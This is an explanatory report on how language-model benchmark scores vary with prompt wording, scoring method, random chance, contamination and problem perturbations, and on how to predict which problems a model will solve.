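The tester writes several versions of each benchmark question that should leave the right answer unchanged, for example by rewording it, adding typos or laying out the options differently. New numbers or an extra condition would make it a different problem. Somebody then has to check the versions, because a small edit can change a question's meaning. For *Brittlebench*, a test from Meta revised in October 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of edit, and human experts checked a smaller sample. Only five of the 2,400 had lost something needed for the answer, typically because of a broken phrase such as "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

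Changing the prompt can change how the model works on a problem, even if the problem itself stays the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares several prompts for reasoning questions. The baseline prompt asks for only the letter of the correct option, while the "format change" prompt tells the model to think step by step. A gap between these two scores would mostly measure the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

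The order of the answer options also needs checking. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that their copy of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 23.8%.

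After these checks, the tester runs every model on every version several times with the same settings. The repeats are expensive, but without them nobody can tell whether a difference in score comes from the wording or from chance.

### Splitting the variation

Let Y be 1 when the model gets a question right and 0 when it gets it wrong, and let p be the share of wordings in which it gets a particular question right. Then

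variance of Y = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p is the item part, which arises because some questions are harder than others. The average of p(1 − p) is the prompt part, which arises when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt part by the total and call the result brittleness.

Suppose a model attempts four questions in many wordings, with success rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Only the fourth question's results vary with the wording. Its variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25 and the others' are zero, so the part of the total variance due to the prompt is 0.25/4, or 0.0625. The brittleness is 0.0625/0.234, or 27%.

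If the tester ran each wording only once, that 27% could be entirely due to chance. A success rate of 0.5 on the fourth question fits several explanations, which only repeated runs can tell apart:

| How the model does on the fourth question | Part due to wording | Part due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always right in half the wordings, always wrong in the others | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time in half the wordings, 20% in the others | 0.0225 | 0.04 |
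| Right 50% of the time in every wording | 0 | 0.0625 |

A model can also have a high brittleness share and a very steady score. For example, a model might always solve 96 of 100 questions and solve the other four in half the wordings. It would score about 98% whatever the wording, but its brittleness would be 51%, because brittleness is a share of the total variation, which is very small here.

A prompt's wording can strongly affect results on single questions while barely changing the average score. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted for about 0.1% of the variation on a set of yes-or-no questions and about 0.01% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures include only a wording's effect on the difficulty of the whole test. Sadrieh measured how much a wording helps on some examples and hurts on others,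 and found that this interaction accounted for 54% of the variability on single examples. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible because gains and losses on single questions can cancel out in the average.

### Results from Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of change to the test questions, in four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and merged or split words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or new lines at both ends of the question. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question in one of three ways. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and misconceptions.

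The table shows the drop in points from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks, for both commercial models and four of the open ones.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
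| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The last column averages the worst cases, whereas the average drop over all 15 changes is 1.5 points for Claude and 4.1 for GPT-5. Some of the changes are also severe. For example, the typo program's default setting alters about half the words in a question, which few users would do. Six benchmarks are too few to show that GPT-5 is more sensitive than Claude to word-level changes, since the 95% intervals overlap, at 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and 4 to 10 for Claude.

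A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours is enough to count as an altered ranking, and would leave a rank correlation of 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation hardly changed the order, with an average correlation of 0.91. New lines or quotation marks at the ends of the question changed it substantially, lowering the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

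Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each version only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits on the effect of wording.

Writing out a reasoning trace only slightly reduced the effect of word-level changes. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions with and without a trace, before and after three kinds of these changes. Its accuracy fell by 2.79 points without a trace (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with one (from 93.0% to 90.6%). GPT-5 graded the traces for coherence and completeness, and rated them slightly lower after the changes.

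GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so these results don't show how it behaves at full effort. It scored 74% on the unaltered questions, well below the 82% of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model. Another weakness is that the scoring program read only the letter a model placed inside an answer tag, even though the instructions allowed models to reason before answering a multiple-choice question.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

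Some Brittlebench results look like failures to answer in the required form. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11%. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no letter that the scoring program could read.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that rigid scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without using a written answer. In the alternative method, another language model read each response and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

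On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful scoring program can do as well as a model judge. On MATH, the conventional scoring already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and rankings were equally stable under both methods.

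This is strong evidence about averages, but the human check by Hua and colleagues shows that whether a single answer is correct still depends on the template. Annotators marked the responses to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same in every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. Hua and colleagues describe the effect on correctness as minimal, which fits the easier tests much better than GPQA.

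The two studies also made different changes. Hua's templates reworded the instructions and changed the answer format but didn't add typos or stray spaces to the question. Paraphrasing did little harm in Brittlebench either, except to GPT-5. Current models seem to handle clean rewording well, at least on average, but damaged text less well.

A strict scorer is sometimes right. When Brittlebench split and misspelled words in programming problems, Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37% to 1%. The model had copied the broken spacing into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number". Its reasoning may have been sound, but the program still wouldn't have run. Manik and Wang found that some of the apparent mathematical failures of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning were missing or unreadable final answers. Testers should count such responses separately from wrong answers, because they need a different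 fix.

### Reasoning models with their reasoning switched on

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert persona and a method to follow, and a third told the model to reply with only a letter. The models could reason before answering under all three prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. For both models, statistical tests established that any differences between prompts were smaller than 2 points.

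Scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation, so a weaker model is more informative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and 158 right that it had previously missed. The outcome therefore changed on 30% of the test, while the average rose by less than a point. Much of that change was probably chance, because when Ku asked the same questions five times unchanged, the model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

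*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found leading reasoning models more robust to paraphrase than earlier work had suggested, although it studied moral judgements, which have no answer key. These results suggest that rewording instructions barely changes a strong reasoning model's average score. They don't cover typos or padding on problems the model finds hard, where its score could drop.

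### Training models to ignore wording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible mechanism. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. One might expect two prompts with the same meaning to end up close together, as pictures of the same kind of object do in an image classifier. Instead they moved apart. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between them grew from nearly 0 to about 70. The researchers use the approximate inequality

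difference in log probability of the answer ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the prompts

where the gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in those numbers. A large limit permits a large difference without showing that there is one. But when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, sensitivity fell, which supports their account. They tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

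The obvious remedy is to train on several wordings of each task, but different wordings can push a model's weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh found that at least two wordings conflicted in this way for 57% of the weights, and that averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. One of the two methods in the thesis drops the smallest pushes on each weight, then averages only those in the majority direction. The other drops pushes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When all the weights were trained, both methods nearly halved the variance on single examples with little loss of accuracy. Other methods, including plain training on several wordings, raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance. These experiments concern instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, so they don't show whether the gain would survive later reinforcement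 learning.

Users can write more specific prompts even though they can't retrain a model. For *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 12,000 requests in ten ways and had a language model grade the responses from 1 to 100. An automatic editor that added technical terms and explicit directions reduced the spread of grades on programming tasks by 41%. They also report a "scaling law" in which requests with higher average grades have less spread, but part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the responses to ten versions are graded 90 and the response to an eleventh is graded 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16. Some of the rewritten requests also added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so a different response was sometimes reasonable.

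### Chance

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, but two runs can still differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server handles together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. This can happen at many points in a long reasoning trace.

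Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models on mathematics tests with 20 random seeds each. The seed fixes the random choices made during testing, not training. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on another competition with 40 questions. Scores varied much less on larger tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on a set of 500 problems.

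Other details of the setup affected scores. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on five computer clusters gave AIME averages up to 8 points apart, though chance may account for part of that gap. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored the same with both. Cutting off long responses lowered scores, as did leaving out the chat format the model was trained on.

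Noise of this size can make a model appear to have improved when it has not. The OpenRS project reported gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the comparison over several seeds and found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, did improve, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning on base models also produced clear gains, so the criticism applies to particular claims and not to reinforcement learning as a whole.

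#### Why more runs are not enough

A score of 50% from one run on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Repeating the run reduces only part of this uncertainty, because the choice of questions contributes to it too. With n questions and r runs in a fixed wording,

(standard error)² = item part/n + chance part/(n × r)

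The DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and a single run estimates its accuracy on similar questions with a standard error of 8.3 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 6.9 points, but reducing it below 6.7 would require more questions, no matter how many runs are added. The standard deviation between runs on the same questions is 4.8 points and falls to 1.5 for an average of ten, so repeated runs are very useful for comparing two models on the same test.

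Testers often don't repeat their runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that most comparisons on AIME 2025 used a single run, and warns that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions. Scores on larger tests vary less between runs. In *PoTRE* (2026), which tested a reasoning system on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, scores from identical reruns had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. *DERELAB* (2026) generates new questions about rules with exceptions, so it can directly measure how the choice of questions affects scores. Over 20 separate draws of easy questions, about 95% of the variation in accuracy was between models and conditions, and about 5% was between draws.

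Variation on single tasks matters more to a user with one job to do. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated tasks with identical prompts and found that all attempts had the same outcome in 81% to 97% of cases. In the rest, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

### A minimum standard for reporting a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, a full account of the settings, and publication of the prompts and responses. Their list says little about wording. A report of a reasoning score should include at least:

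- the model version, the exact prompts, the reasoning setting, the temperature, the limit on output, and the hardware and software;
- the average, lowest and highest scores over at least five wordings that somebody has checked;
- repeated runs of each wording, so that readers can separate wording from chance;
- the share of responses from which the scorer could read no answer;
- an error range that allows for the choice of questions as well as for variation between runs;
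- for a comparison of two models, the results question by question, with the same wordings for both.

An entry might then give a score of 71% on 500 problems, averaged over five wordings with four runs of each. It would also give the range across wordings (69% to 73%), the 95% interval for similar problems (67% to 75%) and the share of responses that were unreadable (1%). This takes 20 times as many attempts as a single run. A tester who can't run that many could use 100 randomly chosen problems to measure the effects of wording and chance, then run the full benchmark once.

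## Changing the problem to see whether the ability carries over

A model may keep its score through every rewording of a problem and still have learned only that problem. To check for this, testers change the problem itself by putting in new numbers or names, adding an irrelevant sentence, altering a condition so that the old method no longer works, or making a puzzle longer. If the original score reflects reasoning, it should stay the same when the changed problem is equally hard, and drop only as much as the added difficulty justifies when it is harder. Most disputes about these tests are about how large a drop the added difficulty justifies.

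### Has the model seen the test?

The main reason to doubt a score is contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the model's training data. A common check gives the model the first part of a problem and compares its continuation with the original text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a test of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It could do this for almost none of the problems published after its training.

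The check can flag problems a model has never seen and miss ones it has. When models received 80% of each problem, it flagged 6.2% of AIME 2026, a contest newer than every model in the study, because the few missing words were sometimes easy to guess. It also found almost no recall in reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on the heavily flagged Qwen models, so a low recall score doesn't show that a model never trained on the problems. Contamination may be growing, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that it worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models.

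Developers can also look for memorised answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, part of a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how a Claude model compared each software fix with the official one and rated how likely the fix was to be memorised. Mythos Preview's gains on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic removed the suspicious fixes, according to *Overview*, another part of the summary. But Anthropic left out one image-question benchmark because it could not resolve the contamination.

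### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers a program could replace. They kept the new numbers close to the original ranges so that the arithmetic would not get much harder. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

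Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data, but chance could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 16 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much easier for the model than others, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is still weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

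A second result is harder to explain by chance. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new versions. If each model were equally likely to score above or below the middle, independently of the others, this would happen about once in 2,000 times. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, which may have been slightly easier than the new versions. Contamination is a plausible explanation for the large drops in some models, but GPT-4o's drop was already negligible in 2024.

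The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant sentence to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65%, and Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the extra sentence. Sampling error can't explain drops of that size, but the models tested date from 2024. *Soohak* (2026) notes that GSM8K has since become too easy to separate the best models.

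### Edits that break the old method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made a more demanding test from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote two edits of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The original method still worked after the simple edit, usually a change of numbers, but failed after the hard edit. Both edits changed the answer, so a model could not succeed by repeating the original one. A second annotator checked each edit.

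Some of the problems came from MATH's training set and some from its test set. Comparing the two is useful because a model is more likely to have memorised the training problems.

| Model | Training problems, original → simple edit | Test problems, original → simple edit | All problems, original → hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 → 93.3 | 94.8 → 97.4 | 94.3 → 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 → 61.0 | 64.3 → 63.5 | 67.0 → 39.4 |
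| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.3 → 26.1 | 36.6 → 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 | 21.1 → 5.7 |

Much of MetaMath's apparent ability was memorisation. Changing the numbers in the training problems lowered its score on them by 25 points, to about its score on the test problems. Llama shows a milder version of the same pattern, and o1-mini shows almost none of it.

Simple edits lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points across all 18 models, and hard edits lowered them by about 20. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit together is 1/12. The hard edit puts the presenters in order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those failures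 it reduced the new question to the old one. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard edits and attributed 40% to memorised methods or answers. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 64%.

The hard edits also made the problems harder, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and so does *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025). Even a model that had memorised nothing would therefore have shown some of the 20-point drop.

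Such drops can look larger when they are reported as a share of the original score. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems using a statistical model of their difficulty and reported an average drop of 21.73% by this measure. One model's 80% drop on AIME problems was a fall from 16.7% to 3.3%, equivalent to solving one problem out of 30 instead of five.

### Separating memorisation from difficulty

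To separate the two causes, a tester needs new, unpublished problems at two levels of difficulty, one matching the originals and the other matching the altered versions. In this invented example, two models have identical scores on the original and altered problems:

| Problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 |
| Fresh, as hard as the originals | 90 | 80 |
| Fresh, as hard as the altered ones | 70 | 75 |
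| Altered | 70 | 70 |

Both models score 20 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Model A's score drops just as much between the two fresh sets, so difficulty explains its whole drop. Model B's score drops only 5 points between the fresh sets, so difficulty explains 5 of its 20 points. Another 10 come from doing better on the originals than on equally hard fresh problems, which suggests contamination. The last 5 come from doing worse on the altered problems than on equally hard fresh ones, probably because their resemblance to the originals misled it.

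With 100 problems in each set, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, so it would be barely detectable. With 1,000 problems in each set, the standard error is 1.6 points. The tester also has to measure difficulty independently, for example by how many people solve each problem. Other models' results are a poor guide to difficulty if those models have seen the original problems, because the originals will then look too easy.

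Annual contests allow a rough version of this comparison. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) noted that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models did worse. This is consistent with models having trained on the older test's questions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the MathArena project also found evidence of such contamination in AIME 2024. But each contest has only 30 questions, and people and models may find different questions hard.

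### Puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, used puzzles because a tester can make them harder without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together.

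Every reasoning model tested fell to almost zero accuracy once the puzzles were large enough. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and virtually none with nine. Most models failed river crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, although three pairs take only 11 moves. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

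A sharp fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning has broken down, because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves) but only 28% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves). However, a constant error rate doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, because its moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew. It was nearly perfect with five disks, yet with eight disks its first error typically came at around move 40. An error rate of about one move in 40 would have ruined more than half of its five-disk solutions.

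#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the study had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Models sometimes stopped listing moves to keep their answers short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

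Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen described it as a joke full of errors. But its point about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted the river results to fewer than six pairs. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The output limit doesn't explain the main Hanoi result, because the models failed at eight or nine disks, and even 12 disks fit within the 64,000 tokens allowed, at about 10 tokens per move. Writing the program is also a different task, since the standard solution is famous and the computer carries out the moves.

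Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time so that the model didn't need to produce long outputs, but it still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it did far better than the Apple results suggested. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat, so solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

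Whether these tests should allow tools depends on what the tester wants to predict. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools it normally comes with. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a model which can't carry out steps reliably may not use tools reliably either. A company deploying a model with a code interpreter should test it with one. A failure without tools is still evidence of how the model will do on jobs where it has to keep track of a changing situation by itself.

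#### What newer models can solve

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models without tools on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both remained stable on river crossings that defeated weaker models, so the early failures on that puzzle do not persist in these two models. GPT-5 Pro also solved every level, up to the sixth, of a puzzle that requires making a list of logical conditions true at the same time.

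All six models still failed harder versions of other puzzles, namely the fifth level of one about measuring water with two jugs and the longest checkers puzzles. Nearly all failed Sudoku at every level, but formatting may partly explain this, because the puzzle and the answer were strings of 81 characters and any formatting error counted as a failure. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so current models may do better.

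A pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether a model chose a wrong move or lost track of the board. *LEAD* (2026) separates these errors by giving the model the best strategy and asking it to write the new position after every move.

### Problems newer than the model

Testing a model on a contest held after its release is the simplest protection against contamination. *Seirênes* (2026) used two contests from February 2026 to check whether gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new problems. Training raised one Qwen model's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%, and another's score on a Harvard–MIT tournament from 31.9% to 39.4%. Both models came out before the contests, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Some benchmark makers write new problems and keep them secret. Secret problems stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the test.

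The strongest models now do very well on new competition problems. Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, scored 97.6% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The problems were at most a few months old. A model as strong as Mythos Preview would probably lose much less accuracy on the hard edits in MATH-Perturb than o1-mini did.

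Some weaknesses persisted in 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems, some of which disguised the text. All the models did relatively well when a transformation replaced one term with another. Averaged over all the transformations, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy for two open-weight models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, fell to zero on some of the disguised texts. Since the changes barely affected competing models, the large drops are better evidence of trouble reading unusual text than of weakness in mathematics.

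A harder test than the kiwi problem adds a sentence that contradicts the rest of the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that whether a model withstood changes to competition problems depended mostly on whether it checked an added premise. A model that solves problems very well can still accept a false statement in the question.

An old test score doesn't predict performance on new problems if models with similar old scores perform very differently on new problems of equal difficulty. A uniform drop would matter less, because a forecaster could subtract it. Suppose five models score between 88% and 90% on an old test, then between 60% and 88% on 1,000 new problems of equal difficulty. Sampling error could not explain that spread, and the old score would be useless for choosing between the models. The simple edits in MATH-Perturb produced less extreme differences. Across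 the 18 models, scores on the original and edited problems differed by an average of 3.4 points, and the largest difference was 13.6 points, for MetaMath.

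## Predicting which problems a model will solve

DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME problems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) that this average hardly helps predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. An average may be enough for a company that is choosing between two models, or that processes thousands of answers and can tolerate a known share of errors. But a user with one problem needs to know how likely the model is to solve it in order to decide whether to trust the answer, check it or do the work by hand.

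A less accurate system can be safer than a more accurate one if people can foresee its failures. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, give the example of a self-driving car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. Its owner can take the wheel after dark. If a car misses fewer pedestrians overall but does so at random, its owner can't know when to take over.

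### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor gives each problem a probability that the model will solve it. The predictor is calibrated if the model solves about 80% of the problems given 80%, about 30% of those given 30%, and so on. To calculate the calibration error, testers usually sort the predictions into bands by probability and find the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share of problems solved. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more problems.

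Discrimination means that solved problems get higher predicted probabilities than unsolved ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average of (prediction − result)², where the result is 1 for solved and 0 for unsolved. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

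Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. Three invented predictors would score as follows:

| Predictions | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every problem | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 98% for 50 problems (49 solved), 62% for the rest (31 solved) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 30% for every solved problem, 10% for every unsolved one | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The predictor that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which problems to give the model. The one that gives 30% and 10% has the worst Brier score, but anyone who had seen its past results could use it to pick out every solvable problem. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a tester can use past results to convert the stated odds into accurate ones. If a predictor gives every problem the same odds, converting them can't add discrimination.

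Like other measures of forecasting skill, the AUROC goes up when a test includes obvious cases, such as simple sums alongside olympiad problems.

### Human judgements of difficulty

The simplest predictor is a person's sense of how hard a problem is. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models still failed on some problems people found easy, even in subjects where the models solved harder ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

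Early reasoning models reduced this problem but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 still did better on the common versions and used fewer tokens on them. A model's odds of solving a problem can therefore depend on how often that kind of task appears in ordinary text, as well as on how hard the problem looks to a person.

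### Rating the demands of a problem

Zhou and colleagues tried to replace this vague sense of difficulty with 18 separate scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and finding relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the problem is and how long a competent person would need to solve it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example problems for every level. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 63 tasks, and on a sample of these its ratings closely matched the consensus of five people.

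The researchers then ran 15 models on all the problems. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict from the 19 numbers how likely the model was to solve a problem. They tested it on new problems from tasks in its training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out. The table gives the AUROC for five models and the average for all 15, weighted toward the more accurate models.

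| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Calibration was excellent on familiar tasks, with an average error of 0.01, and still good on new benchmarks, at 0.04. The ratings also predicted success on new benchmarks better than the alternatives did. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text matched the ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. A predictor based on the average meaning of the words fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

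The larger drop for reasoning models matters because the strongest models now reason at length. Zhou and colleagues think their collection had too few problems hard enough to make strong models fail, and did not cover some combinations of demands. If they are right, more and harder problems would help, but they have not yet shown this.

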